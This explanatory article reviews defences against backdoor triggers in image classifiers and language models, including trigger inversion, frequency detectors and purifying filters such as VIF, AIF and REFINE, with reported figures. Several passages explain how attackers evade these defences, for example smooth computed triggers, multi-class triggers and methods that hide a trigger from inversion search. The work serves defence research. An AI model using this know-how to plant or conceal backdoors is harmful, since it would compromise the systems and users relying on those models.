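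STRIP blends the input with another picture, which in effect produces a different image, and a trigger pattern generated for one image does not work on another. A warp may similarly fail to survive blending because the picture that STRIP mixes in is not warped.

STRIP also did poorly against strong noise overlays. Do and colleagues suggest that a heavily triggered image looks like pure noise, so blending it with a clean picture only makes that picture noisy. The model then labels the clean picture, and its predictions vary as they would for a clean input.

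Newer filters of this type have similar gaps. Scale-up and IBD-PSC also look for predictions that stay stable when they should change, though they use other kinds of disturbance. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), both were effective against three established attacks but could not detect a new one called Grond.

### Traces in the high frequencies

Many triggers leave a trace that is easier to see in an image's frequencies than in its pixels. Frequency means how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next. A row of sky might have the brightness values 100, 102, 104 and 106, which change slowly, so its frequency is low. If a trigger replaces the middle two values with 255 and 0, the brightness jumps by 155, then 255, then 106, which adds high frequencies.

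In natural photographs, the strength of a frequency f is roughly proportional to 1/f², so there is little high-frequency content to mask a trigger.

Zeng and colleagues examined a range of triggers and found unusually strong high frequencies in all of them. A patch has sharp edges. An overlay combines two unrelated pictures, which makes neighbouring pixels differ more than usual. Even a fake smile added by an image generator has these high frequencies, because the generator makes the picture by enlarging a smaller internal version of it.

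They then repeated the test with the same imitation triggers but converted every image into its frequencies before training the detector. On CIFAR-10, detection of the white square rose from 1.38% to 90.50%, and detection of the Hello Kitty overlay rose from 30.90% to 96.30%. Across photographs, traffic signs and faces, the detector caught an average of 98.5% of triggers, none of which had been in its training data.

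This is the strongest result for a keyed filter on unseen triggers, but the triggers were partly familiar. The white square resembles the white blocks in the training data, and the Hello Kitty overlay resembles the faint second pictures. Zeng and colleagues chose their five alterations because these alterations follow the same general methods as the attacks.

The false alarm rate also varied between datasets. The accuracy figures imply that the detector flagged about 2% of clean photographs and 1% of clean faces, but 12% of clean traffic signs. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 flagged about 63% of clean traffic signs. Further training with 100 clean signs reduced this to about 17%, but detection of the Hello Kitty overlay fell to 45.67%. What counts as an unusual frequency depends on the clean images, so the defender has to fit the detector to the data as well as to the triggers.

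Some triggers leave no unusual trace for a filter to detect. In *CLEANN*, Javaheripi, Samragh and colleagues (2020) built a filter that learns normal frequencies from clean images alone and suppresses regions that depart from them. They warned that a physical trigger, such as a sticky note on a road sign, might get past this filter, so they added a second check on the classifier's internal features.

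An attacker can also design a digital trigger without high frequencies. Zeng and colleagues tried blurring existing triggers to remove their high frequencies, but this worked poorly. The blurred triggers succeeded only 75.54% of the time on average, and the trojaned models' clean accuracy fell to 76.29%, compared with 85.50% for a clean model.

Computing a smooth trigger from scratch worked much better. The algorithm started with a blank pattern, then repeatedly found which changes would push images towards a target label, blurred those changes and added them to the pattern. The finished trigger worked 97.25% of the time, and clean accuracy was 84.54%. Neither the trigger nor the images that carried it had the usual high-frequency trace.

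A trigger can therefore work without the property that made nearly every earlier trigger detectable. Earlier attackers had no reason to avoid that property.

### When is a key worth having?

A filter keyed to known triggers is useful when attackers reuse triggers. They might do so because if many people download the same trojaned model, the same trigger works on every copy. A user who catches the trigger can share it so the others can filter for it.

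Even a known trigger can appear on an object where the filter hasn't seen it before. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (Stein, Mahyari and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a detector that scans images before anyone trains a model on them. The detector learns to represent triggers and objects separately, so it can recognise a square patch on a yield sign even if it has only seen that patch on stop signs.

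Stein and colleagues report that the detector works well on new combinations of triggers and objects. However, its training included each of those triggers and objects, so the result does not show that it can recognise a new kind of trigger.

Lelle built a detector that tests a language model for trojans by trying a list of phrases. When the list included phrases close to the trigger, the detector distinguished trojaned models from clean ones perfectly. When the list had no such phrases, it still caught 83% to 87% of trojaned models with no false alarms. But when Lelle switched to a longer trigger made of common words, the trojan responded to none of the other types of phrase on the list, and one of the detector's two measures failed completely.

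Trigger inversion can supply the pattern a filter looks for even when no one has seen the trigger, but it often assumes a particular type of trigger, such as a patch. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) warns that detectors that make such an assumption may fail when the attacker uses another type.

A detector can catch more unknown triggers if the defender trains it on the right example. After their detector had learned one blurred pattern and missed the rest, Zeng and colleagues trained it on the smooth trigger they had computed. It then caught an average of 89.37% of blurred triggers it had never seen. It identified the smooth trigger itself with 82.49% accuracy, and the attack success rate of the strongest smooth trigger fell to 19.72%.

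Zeng and colleagues explain this by measuring how far images with each kind of trigger lie from clean images in the detector's internal representation. Images with the smooth trigger were the closest. If clean images lay at 0 on a line, images with the smooth trigger at 4 and those with an ordinary blurred trigger at 10, a detector trained on the blurred trigger might draw its boundary halfway, at 5, and miss the smooth one. A detector trained on the smooth trigger might draw its boundary at 2 and catch both.

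This works only if the triggers differ from clean images in roughly the same direction. All the triggers in this test were smooth patterns added to an image, so a detector trained on them may miss a warp or a pair of glasses used as a trigger.

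## Can the defender recover the trigger from the model?

A trojaned model responds to its trigger, so its weights must hold some information about the trigger. In trigger inversion, the defender tries to extract this information by searching the model for a pattern that activates the trojan, then builds a filter based on that pattern. The search needs some clean images but no triggered ones.

Recovering the trigger usually also requires access to the model's weights. The search starts with a blank or random pattern and repeatedly uses the weights to calculate how a small change at each pixel would affect the output. A customer who can only send pictures to a vendor's server would have to work from the model's answers alone. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) studies how many answers it takes to recover a working trigger this way.

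### The smallest pattern that changes every label

The best-known inversion method is Neural Cleanse. Wang and colleagues reasoned that making a clean model label every traffic sign "stop" would require large changes to the images. If the model has a trojan whose target is "stop", the attacker's small patch is enough. The smallest pattern that sends every image to the target class is therefore no larger than the trigger.

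Neural Cleanse looks for this smallest pattern for each class in turn. For a class t, it adjusts a mask m and a pattern p to minimise the following loss, averaged over the defender's clean images:

L = ℓ(t, f((1 − m) · x + m · p)) + λ · |m|

Here x is a clean image, and (1 − m) · x + m · p is the same image with the candidate trigger stamped on it. f is the model's prediction for the stamped image. ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives class t a low probability. |m| is the sum of the mask's values over all pixels, so a solid 4 × 4 patch has a size of 16.

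The weight λ sets how much a small mask counts relative to success in changing the label. If λ were 0, the search could cover the whole image with a picture of a stop sign, which any model would label "stop". Neural Cleanse adjusts λ during the search to find a small pattern that still changes the label of more than 99% of the clean images.

The search produces one mask per class, and Neural Cleanse flags any class whose mask is abnormally small. Suppose a model has five classes with mask sizes of 14, 70, 80, 90 and 100. The median is 80, and the distances from it are 66, 10, 0, 10 and 20, which have a median of 10. Multiplying this by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives about 14.8. The first class has an anomaly index of 66 / 14.8, or about 4.5. This is above the threshold of 2, so Neural Cleanse would report a trojan that targets the first class.

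Wang and colleagues tried this on six trojaned models and their clean versions. The index was above 3 for every trojaned model and below 2 for every clean one. But in a face-recognition model with 1,283 people, the method also flagged 23 people the attacker had not targeted. Searching all 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours. Stopping most searches early and finishing only the promising ones reduced this to 1.3 hours.

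### How close is the recovered pattern?

The recovered patterns worked more than 97.5% of the time, but they were not copies of the attacker's triggers.

| Model | Size of attacker's trigger | Size of recovered mask |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.00 |
| German traffic signs | 16 | 14.71 |
| Faces from YouTube | 25 | 22.79 |
| Faces of public figures | 576 | 171.11 |
| Faces, computed square | 3,481 | 311.24 |
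| Faces, computed watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 |

In the first four models, the trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner. The recovered pattern appeared in the same place, with some pixels missing or the wrong colour. Wang and colleagues explain that the model may not have learned the exact shape and colour of the square, and that the search drops any pixel that isn't needed to activate the trojan.

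In the last two models, the attacker had computed the trigger to excite particular neurons. The recovered patterns were less than a sixth of the original trigger's size and appeared in other parts of the image. They exploited the same trojan, but a filter matching their pixels would not have detected the attacker's trigger.

### From a pattern to a filter

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the neuron activations that the patterns cause. They found the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most to the recovered pattern, and flagged any input that activated those neurons strongly. At a false alarm rate of 5%, this filter missed less than 1.63% of triggered images in the four models with white-square triggers, and 4.3% and 28.5% in the two models with computed triggers.

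The same kind of filter did worse when Do and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 photographs with 20 different patches as triggers. It missed almost none of the triggered images at a false alarm rate of 10%, but missed 78.9% of them at 5%.

To purify inputs instead of rejecting them, the defender stamps the recovered pattern onto clean images and trains a generator to return the originals, as with an auto-encoder for known triggers. If the recovered pattern is close to the real one, the generator can remove the trigger and leave most of the picture alone. (The pattern can also help to repair the model. When Wang and colleagues retrained their six models on stamped images with correct labels, attack success fell to 6.7% or less.)

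### Triggers that the search misses

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, that the same pattern works on every image, and that the attacker targets only one or a few classes. An attacker can break each of these assumptions.

On traffic signs, the method stopped flagging the target class once the white square grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. At that size, the recovered mask was no smaller than the masks for ordinary classes. The limit depends on the model. It was 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for YouTube faces.

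Giving many classes their own triggers also hides the trojan, because a small mask is no longer unusual. On traffic signs, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes had a trigger. The search still recovered patterns that looked like the real triggers, so a cautious defender could skip the outlier test and treat every pattern as suspect. When Wang and colleagues gave all 43 classes a trigger and retrained the model against all 43 recovered patterns, average attack success fell to 2.83%.

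A single trigger that targets every class is harder to find. Do and colleagues trained models in which the trigger moves each class to the next one, so that a cat becomes a deer and a deer becomes a dog. Neural Cleanse failed completely against this attack because it looks for a pattern that turns every image into a deer, for example, while the trigger does this only to cats. Wang and colleagues suggest searching each pair of classes separately for triggers that work on only some images. For 43 classes, that means 1,806 searches instead of 43.

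Do and colleagues also tried to recover triggers from the attack that generates a new pattern for each image. They modelled the trigger in three ways:

- They searched for a separate mask and pattern for each clean image. Even if this had worked, it would have revealed nothing about the triggers for new images.
- They trained a network to take any image and produce a mask and pattern for it.
- They trained a network to produce the whole triggered image, and treated the difference from the original as the trigger.

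None of these restored the attacker's patterns, and neither did Neural Cleanse, probably because many different patterns can push any one image into the target class. Requiring a single pattern to work on every image rules out most of them, but this doesn't help when the real trigger changes with the image. Do and colleagues instead trained a filter on invented triggers, which doesn't require recovering the real one.

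### Searching beyond patches

A mask and a pattern of pixels cannot describe every trigger. One attack rounds the colour values in an image to coarser steps. With steps of 50, a brightness of 130 becomes 150 and a brightness of 110 becomes 100, so the change depends on the original image.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, dealt with this by letting the search choose how to represent the image:

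x' = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · p)

The function φ converts the image from pixels into another form, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. The mask and pattern apply to the converted image. If φ changes nothing, this is the ordinary formula for a patch or an overlay. With other choices of φ, the formula can describe warps, rounding and the colour filters of photo apps. UNICORN uses two neural networks for φ and φ⁻¹ and trains them together with the mask and pattern.

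So much freedom would let the search find many kinds of changes that fool the model, so UNICORN adds constraints. The two networks must undo each other, the mask must stay small, and the triggered image must look like the original. The pattern must also activate a limited set of internal features that produce the target label whatever else is in the image, as a trojan would. Across eight attacks, the recovered triggers worked 95.60% of the time on average.

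*Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents BTI-DBF, a method that makes no direct assumption about the trigger's size or shape. It first identifies the model's internal features that lead to correct answers on clean images, and treats the rest as belonging to the trojan. It then trains a generator to alter images so that the trojan features change as much as possible and the others as little as possible.

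*BAN* (2024) points out that the first step can go wrong because nothing limits how many features the method counts as benign. Counting more features as benign improves the model's answers, so the search may include all of them and leave none for the trojan. *BAN* offers a corrected version.

### How well do the resulting filters work?

Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *REFINE*, turned all three inversion methods into purifying filters and tested them against seven attacks, using CIFAR-10 and photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. The table gives the attack success rate after filtering for five of these. Before filtering, the rate was at least 95% in every case except the label-consistent attack on ImageNet, where it was 80.96%. In a label-consistent attack, the poisoned training images keep their correct labels.

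| Trigger or attack | Neural Cleanse, CIFAR-10 | UNICORN, CIFAR-10 | BTI-DBF, CIFAR-10 | BTI-DBF, ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 37.40% | 22.96% | 5.60% | 6.17% |
| Overlay | 89.47% | 53.46% | 61.52% | 97.67% |
| Warp | 6.24% | 6.67% | 4.37% | 92.17% |
| Rotation | 5.88% | 0.87% | 4.80% | 6.94% |
| Label-consistent | 38.66% | 1.89% | 88.92% | 73.81% |

BTI-DBF stopped the patch on both datasets but lowered clean accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-10 and one on the ImageNet subset. It did little against the overlay, especially on the larger ImageNet pictures. Chen, Shao and colleagues compared the recovered patterns with the real ones and found that BTI-DBF reconstructed the patch well, but its version of the overlay looked very different from the attacker's.

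A method can lower an attack's success rate without finding the trigger. Neural Cleanse can only recover patterns stamped onto an image, so it cannot recover a rotation, yet its filter cut the success rate of the rotation attack on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 5.88%. Clean accuracy also fell from 92.48% to 72.28%, so the filter probably worked by distorting every image. UNICORN's good result against the label-consistent attack came with a similar drop in clean accuracy, from 92.12% to 75.10%.

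These figures come from the developers of a rival filter that does not use inversion, and they do not include recovered accuracy. But *Checkerboard* (2026) later found the same weakness in BTI-DBF, using a dense pattern over the whole image as the trigger. BTI-DBF's generated images were spread almost evenly over all the classes, so the recovered pattern had no consistent target. *Checkerboard* suggests that BTI-DBF has trouble isolating a trigger that overlaps with the picture everywhere.

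Recovering the trigger also depends on the trojan's effect inside the model. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* separated features in a similar way to BTI-DBF for a range of attacks. Warps, colour rounding and patterns generated for each image produced prominent trojan features. Grond and several other attacks produced much fainter ones, and defences generally worked less well against those attacks.

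### Pseudo-triggers

An inversion method looks for any pattern that fools the model, and one other than the attacker's trigger is called a pseudo-trigger. Many pseudo-triggers exist because even neural networks that nobody has tampered with are sensitive to small, carefully computed changes in their input.

Others come from shortcuts that the model learned by itself. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that associates cows with grassy backgrounds because its training pictures nearly always showed the two together. The report sums up TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting trojans. In the programme's tests on models that locate objects in images, computed patches could fool even clean models more than 50% of the time. Patterns recovered from trojaned models often worked only 50% to 70% of the time,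 so a defender could not always tell trojaned models from clean ones by success rate alone.

A filter trained on a pseudo-trigger removes the wrong pattern. Chen, Shao and colleagues warn that it may damage features the model needs while leaving the real trigger largely intact. The filter trained on pairs did this in the two-pixel example when it was applied to an unknown trigger. The defender would get no warning, because the filter would work perfectly against the pattern the search had found.

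Even a recovered pattern that sets off the trojan can be a poor guide to the real trigger. In the face-recognition model with the computed square, Wang and colleagues switched off the 30% of neurons that responded most to the recovered pattern. The recovered pattern then worked only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's square still worked 87.3% of the time.

Reese and colleagues describe Ex-Ray, a check for natural pseudo-triggers. It compares the internal features that a recovered pattern changes with those that distinguish the two classes in clean images. Suppose two people differ only in their noses. If a pattern makes the model confuse them by changing only the features for noses, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. A defender can use Ex-Ray to rule out a pattern, but not to find the actual trigger.

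Attackers can also make the real trigger harder to find. The search moves toward the trigger in small steps, and it relies on nearby patterns slightly activating the trojan to guide each step. *What Response Marginals Miss* describes two attacks that remove this guidance. GRASP narrows the range of patterns around the trigger that activate the trojan, and BELT trains the model not to respond to inexact copies. With both attacks, the trigger itself works about as well as before.

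### What inversion does achieve

Inversion is better at revealing that a model has a trojan than at recovering the trigger. In the TrojAI contests, research teams had to tell clean models from trojaned ones. Reese and colleagues call inversion "arguably the most successful approach" there, especially as the models grew larger. It performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds.

One team's inversion methods scored between 0.90 and 1.00 in twelve rounds on images, text and object detection. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The design of the search made a large difference. In a 2021 round on image classifiers, the three teams that used inversion scored 0.61, 0.90 and 0.93.

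A method can detect a trojan without recovering its trigger. Neural Cleanse did not recover the triggers that change with every image, yet Do and colleagues found that it flagged the trojaned models on three of their four datasets. The filters they built from the patterns it produced were ineffective on two of those three, traffic signs and celebrity faces. Detection would still be useful to a buyer who could return the model or have it repaired.

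Recent methods extend inversion to other kinds of model. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) recovers triggers from trojaned image generators. The recovered triggers were closer to the real ones than those from two earlier methods, and better at making the generator produce the attacker's picture.

Text is harder to search because a word cannot change by a small amount. Reese and colleagues describe one solution, which starts with a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary and gradually shifts the weight onto one. *CSO-LLM* (2026) searches over actual words instead. It tested inversion on language models with two triggers, "mb" and "Tell me seriously". Several older methods recovered "mb" in some models but not others. *CSO-LLM* did much better, particularly on the longer phrase.

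*BadLLM-TG* (2026) trains a language model to write candidate triggers and rewards it when they work. The defender then retrains the suspect model on correctly labelled text that contains these triggers. This repairs the model itself, so it doesn't help a defender who can only filter inputs.

BAIT, which won both of TrojAI's contests on large language models, searches for the text that the attacker wants the model to produce, not for the trigger. Once a trojaned model has the first word of that text, it tends to continue with the rest even when the trigger is absent. BAIT therefore tries each word in the vocabulary as a starting point and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns unusually high probability. Its average score was 0.98 on a collection of clean and trojaned models, compared with 0.61 for methods that searched for the trigger and the output together. But a defender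 who knows the attacker's output still doesn't know which words to filter from the input.

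## Can a filter be trained without knowing the trigger?

When the search for a trigger fails, the defender can still try to train a filter that would remove it. Do and colleagues did this after failing to recover the patterns of the attack that changes its trigger with every image. They set two conditions for a good filter:

- A clean image must come out looking much the same, and the classifier must give it the same label.
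- A triggered image must come out close to its clean version, and the classifier must give it the clean version's label.

Meeting the first condition keeps clean accuracy high. Meeting the second lowers attack success and raises recovered accuracy.

The defender can use clean images to train a filter only for the first condition. A filter that returns every input unchanged meets that condition perfectly but removes no triggers. Training therefore needs a substitute for the triggered images the defender lacks.

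*Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) describes a filter for a model's internal features. It starts with an imaginary defender who knows both the trigger and the target class T. That defender can train the filter with the loss −log(1 − s), where s is the probability that the model gives class T to a triggered image. The loss is about 4.6 when s is 0.99 and about 0.1 when s is 0.1, so training pushes the model away from T. A real defender knows neither the trigger nor T, so the method substitutes estimates. It can perform badly if those estimates rest on a wrong guess about the type of attack, such as whether it targets one class or all of them.

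### Training through the classifier

The simplest of Do and colleagues' filters is an auto-encoder with this loss, averaged over clean images with known labels:

L = −log p(y | F(x)) + λ₁ · ‖F(x) − x‖

F(x) is the filtered image, y is the true label of x, and p(y | F(x)) is the probability the classifier assigns to y when given the filtered image. The second term measures how much the filter changes the image, and the weight λ₁ balances the two terms. Training adjusts the filter and keeps the classifier fixed.

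The 2017 auto-encoder used only the second kind of term, without the classifier. Do and colleagues compared the two filters to see what the label term adds. The table shows attack success after filtering.

| Trigger and dataset | 2017 auto-encoder | With the label term |
|---|---|---|
| Warps, CIFAR-10 | 34.85% | 4.82% |
| Warps, traffic signs | 62.33% | 9.83% |
| Warps, celebrity faces | 76.49% | 15.21% |
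| Picture overlays, CIFAR-10 | 35.85% | 37.48% |
| Picture overlays, traffic signs | 52.61% | 52.27% |
| Picture overlays, celebrity faces | 73.63% | 59.39% |

The label term stopped most of the warps but made little difference to picture overlays, except on faces. Do and colleagues say the term prevents the filtered image from misleading the classifier even when that image looks very similar to the original. This can't be the full explanation, because training applies the term only to clean images, which don't mislead the classifier. The filter may learn to strengthen the details that the classifier associates with the correct label, and these may outweigh a faint warp but not a second picture.

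### Limiting how much information passes

Variational input filtering, or VIF, adds a third term that charges the filter for the information it passes on:

L = −log p(y | F(x)) + λ₁ · ‖F(x) − x‖ + λ₂ · D(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here z is the list of numbers in the bottleneck. An ordinary encoder computes each number exactly. VIF's encoder chooses a mean and a spread for each number, and the filter then draws the number at random from that distribution, q(z|x). The default distribution p(z) has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's choice departs from the default. For a single number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is:

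D = ½ · (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If the encoder chooses the default for every image, the penalty is 0, but the number is pure noise and gives the decoder no information about the image. To encode whether the background is light or dark, the encoder could use a mean of 2 for light and −2 for dark, with a standard deviation of 0.5 so that the two rarely overlap. The penalty is then ½ · (4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39), or about 2.3 for each image.

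The charge limits the total amount of information because of this identity:

average of D(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = D(q(z) ‖ p(z)) + I(x, z)

I(x, z) is the mutual information, which measures how much the bottleneck reveals about the image, and q(z) is the distribution of the bottleneck numbers across all images. Neither term on the right can be negative, so the mutual information can't exceed the average charge. An average charge of 20 would allow at most about 29 bits, while an uncompressed 32 × 32 colour image takes up 24,576 bits. The decoder sees only the bottleneck, so the filtered image can't reveal more about the input than the bottleneck does.

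As with the 2017 auto-encoder, training uses this limited information to represent clean images, so little is left for a trigger. The limit therefore substitutes for the triggered images that training lacks. Both methods also lose fine detail in clean images and can let through a trigger that resembles ordinary content.

The limit works only if all the information passes through the bottleneck. The filter with skip connections let nearly every trigger through. Its penalty was almost zero because the image bypassed the bottleneck, and changing λ₂ had no effect on attack success.

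Choosing λ₂ raises the same problem as choosing the width of the bottleneck. Do and colleagues settled on 0.003 because it gave the best recovered accuracy, which they could measure only because they had triggered images. So although VIF can be trained without triggers, they needed triggers to tune it. A defender could reuse their value, but it might not suit a different kind of image.

### Inventing triggers for the filter to undo

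Adversarial input filtering, or AIF, creates its own triggered images. A second network, the generator, takes random noise and a randomly chosen class k and produces a mask and a pattern. Stamping these onto a clean image x gives an image x' with an invented trigger. The generator is trained to make the classifier label x' as class k, both before and after filtering, while keeping the mask small.

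The filter trains on clean images with the two-term loss, plus a loss for the invented triggers:

−λ₄ · log p(y | F(x')) + λ₅ · ‖F(x') − x‖

This is the second condition written as a formula. The filtered image must get the true label y and resemble x, the original image before the generator added the trigger.

The two networks train in turns, so the generator is always being trained to produce triggers that the current filter doesn't block. This can help in the two-pixel example, where a generator trained against the filter that copies the second pixel into both places would start changing the second pixel.

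The filter could learn to copy the smaller pixel value to both pixels, which would restore (4, 2) and (2, 4) to (2, 2). The generator would then start lowering pixels. With only two pixels, the filter can't reliably undo both kinds of change, because (4, 2) could be (2, 2) with one pixel raised or (4, 4) with one lowered. In a photograph, the surrounding pixels usually provide more information about the original values.

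AIF's generator uses almost the same search as Neural Cleanse, but it doesn't have to find the attacker's pattern. A pseudo-trigger is also useful, because once the filter can remove it, the generator has to find a different pattern. The defender doesn't need to know the target class either, since k can be any class.

Do and colleagues capped the size of the mask because the generator made its triggers larger and larger as the filter improved. The triggers eventually hid so much of the image that the filter had trouble learning to restore it. Without the cap, the filter lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by another 0.3 to 1.5 points.

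The cap also weakens their case for using stamping to make triggers. They chose stamping because a full mask can turn any image into any other, and so in principle covers every type of trigger, but a small mask covers far fewer types.

### How well the two methods work

Do and colleagues tested their filters on the same five attacks and four datasets as the 2017 auto-encoder. The patch attack used 20 different patches in random positions, and the picture-overlay attack used five different pictures. They trained each filter on 70% of a dataset's test images and tested it on the other 30%. For CIFAR-10, that meant 7,000 training images, none of which had been used to train the classifier.

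The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 after filtering. The plain filter is the one with only the first two terms.

| Trigger | Plain filter | VIF | AIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 2.30% | 2.52% | 2.37% |
| Noise overlays | 1.01% | 1.22% | 1.14% |
| Picture overlays | 37.48% | 10.52% | 1.96% |
| A new pattern for each image | 16.35% | 3.07% | 5.30% |
| Warps | 4.82% | 3.96% | 1.22% |

All three filters stopped patch and noise triggers, so the advantage of VIF and AIF is against other trigger types. With picture overlays, recovered accuracy was about 61% for the plain filter, 79% for VIF and 88% for AIF. AIF also reduced the attack success rate of warping triggers to 1.22%, although its generator can only stamp patterns, not warp images.

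Clean accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points with the plain filter, 6 to 8 with VIF and 4 to 6 with AIF. According to Do and colleagues, AIF does better than VIF because it discards only information that could be malicious, whereas VIF discards anything that looks like noise.

On traffic signs, picture overlays succeeded 52.27% of the time with the plain filter, 12.12% with VIF and 7.47% with AIF. Neither VIF nor AIF lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.6 points. On faces, the success rate was 14.32% with VIF and 18.40% with AIF. The filtered images show that both methods mostly blur a patch without fully removing it, which is enough to keep the trojan from activating.

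On handwritten digits, every trigger succeeded less than 4% of the time with either filter when the attack had a single target. The filters did much worse when the trigger made the model label each class as the next one. Patches then succeeded 49.67% of the time with VIF and 19.31% with AIF, and patterns generated for each image succeeded 63.58% of the time with VIF and 23.90% with AIF.

Do and colleagues conclude that their filters are not sensitive to the number of target classes. Their results on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs support this, with attack success below 7% in every such test. The results on digits contradict it, and the paper does not explain them.

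### Triggers that hide the picture

The second condition requires the filter to restore the clean image, which is impossible if the trigger covers too much of it. Do and colleagues tested this by enlarging the patches on CIFAR-10 photographs. The last column shows how far VIF's recovered accuracy fell below the classifier's original clean accuracy.

| Patch size | Share of image | Attack success, plain filter | Attack success, AIF | Attack success, VIF | Accuracy lost, VIF |
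|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 2% | 2.30% | 2.37% | 2.52% | 11.27 points |
| 11 × 11 | 12% | 6.33% | 3.33% | 3.89% | 31.07 points |
| 17 × 17 | 28% | 22.52% | 7.56% | 5.41% | 55.60 points |
| 23 × 23 | 52% | 64.41% | 28.07% | 7.22% | 77.73 points |

VIF kept attack success near 7% even when the patch covered half the image. But it could not recover what was under the patch, so the classifier labeled only about 17% of those images correctly, compared with an original clean accuracy of about 95% and 10% for guessing.

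Strong noise overlays gave a similar result. When the noise made up 70% of the image, VIF reduced attack success to 0.22%, but recovered accuracy was about 81 points below the original clean accuracy.

AIF did worse than VIF against these large triggers, and 31.41% of the strongest noise overlays still worked. The cap on the generator's mask had kept AIF from training on triggers of that size, but removing the cap did not improve its results: 29.96% of the largest patches and 38.74% of the strongest noise overlays still worked. VIF may have held up better because its limit on information applies to a trigger of any size.

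### Comparing the labels before and after

A filter that can't restore an image may still help detect the trigger. In filtering-then-contrasting, Do and colleagues run the classifier on both the original input and the filtered version, and reject the input if the labels differ. Kwon's detector makes the same comparison, but with an auto-encoder trained on known triggers.

If the labels agree, the system uses the label of the unfiltered input, so clean images that pass the check lose no accuracy to blurring. However, some clean images fail the check and cause false alarms. On CIFAR-10 with picture overlays, the AIF version missed 2.15% of triggered images and had a false alarm rate of 8.77%, while the VIF version missed 10.89% and had a false alarm rate of 11.03%. On traffic signs, neither version had a false alarm rate above 1.4%.

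The method works less well when the classifier often has low confidence. On faces, AIF lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 6 points, but the false alarm rate was between 16% and 21%. This classifier made many mistakes even without a filter. Filtering often changed one wrong label into another, or into the right one, which sets off an alarm without lowering accuracy.

Do and colleagues recommend the method for large triggers. With the 23 × 23 patch, the VIF-based version missed 6.81% of triggered images and had a false alarm rate of 14.07%. They note that false alarms reduce the number of inputs the system can handle but not its accuracy on the rest. At this false alarm rate, a self-driving car would be unable to use about one clean road sign in seven.

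### Changing what the labels mean

Chen, Shao and colleagues argue that filters have two conflicting goals, damaging triggers and preserving the features that the classifier uses. Their filter, REFINE, avoids the conflict by giving the classifier's outputs new meanings. The idea comes from model reprogramming, which adapts a trained model to a new task by changing its inputs and reinterpreting its outputs, without altering its weights.

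The defender first shuffles the labels so that each one stands for a different class. In one of the paper's examples for CIFAR-10, the output "airplane" means cat, "cat" means ship and "ship" means airplane. An auto-encoder then learns to change each image so that the classifier's output is correct under the new labels. For example, it must turn a picture of a cat into something the classifier labels "airplane".

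Because the labels are shuffled, the filter can no longer succeed on clean images by copying its input. If it left a picture of a cat unchanged, the classifier would output "cat", which now means "ship". This matters because REFINE's auto-encoder is a U-Net, whose skip connections could otherwise carry a trigger straight through.

The defender needs clean images for training but no labels, because the suspect model can supply them. On clean images the trojan stays inactive, so the labels should be about as reliable as the model itself. The training loss is:

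L = L_ce + λ · L_sup

L_ce is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the filtered and reinterpreted output differs from the model's original label. L_sup is a contrastive loss, which makes rewritten images of the same class more alike and those of different classes less alike. Neither term requires the rewritten image to resemble the original, so REFINE drops the first condition's requirement about appearance. People can't recognise anything in the rewritten images, although images of the same class look similar.

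### Results with and without the shuffled labels

Chen, Shao and colleagues tested REFINE against the same seven attacks as the inversion filters. The attacks succeeded between 0.78% and 1.73% of the time on CIFAR-10, and at most 2.71% of the time on ImageNet. The overlay that had defeated the inversion filters succeeded 1.73% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 1.11% on ImageNet.

Clean accuracy fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it rose for three of the seven attacks and fell for the other four, by as much as 4.5 points, although the paper reports an improvement.

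Training the filter without shuffling the labels raised clean accuracy slightly, but five of the seven attacks then succeeded 63% to 75% of the time, and the warping attack succeeded 99.53% of the time. The remaining attack, which used a patch trained to survive shrinking and flipping, succeeded only 1.60% of the time. Removing the contrastive loss instead of the shuffling kept attack success below 6% but lowered clean accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

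The shuffled labels also make the attack success rate harder to interpret. Suppose the attacker's target is "airplane", and a trigger on a picture of a dog gets through the filter intact. The classifier outputs "airplane", which REFINE maps to "cat". The attack counts as a failure because the final label isn't "airplane", but the dog is still mislabeled. Shuffling alone could therefore bring attack success close to zero even if the filter removed no triggers. Taking away the attacker's control over the label has some value, but the triggered images would still be misclassified.

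Recovered accuracy would show whether this happens, but Chen, Shao and colleagues do not report it. For the patch attack on CIFAR-10, however, the rewritten versions of clean and triggered images look very similar, and in the one class they plotted, the classifier's internal features for the two are mixed in a single cluster. This suggests that REFINE removes the patch. There is no such evidence for the overlay, the warp or the rotation.

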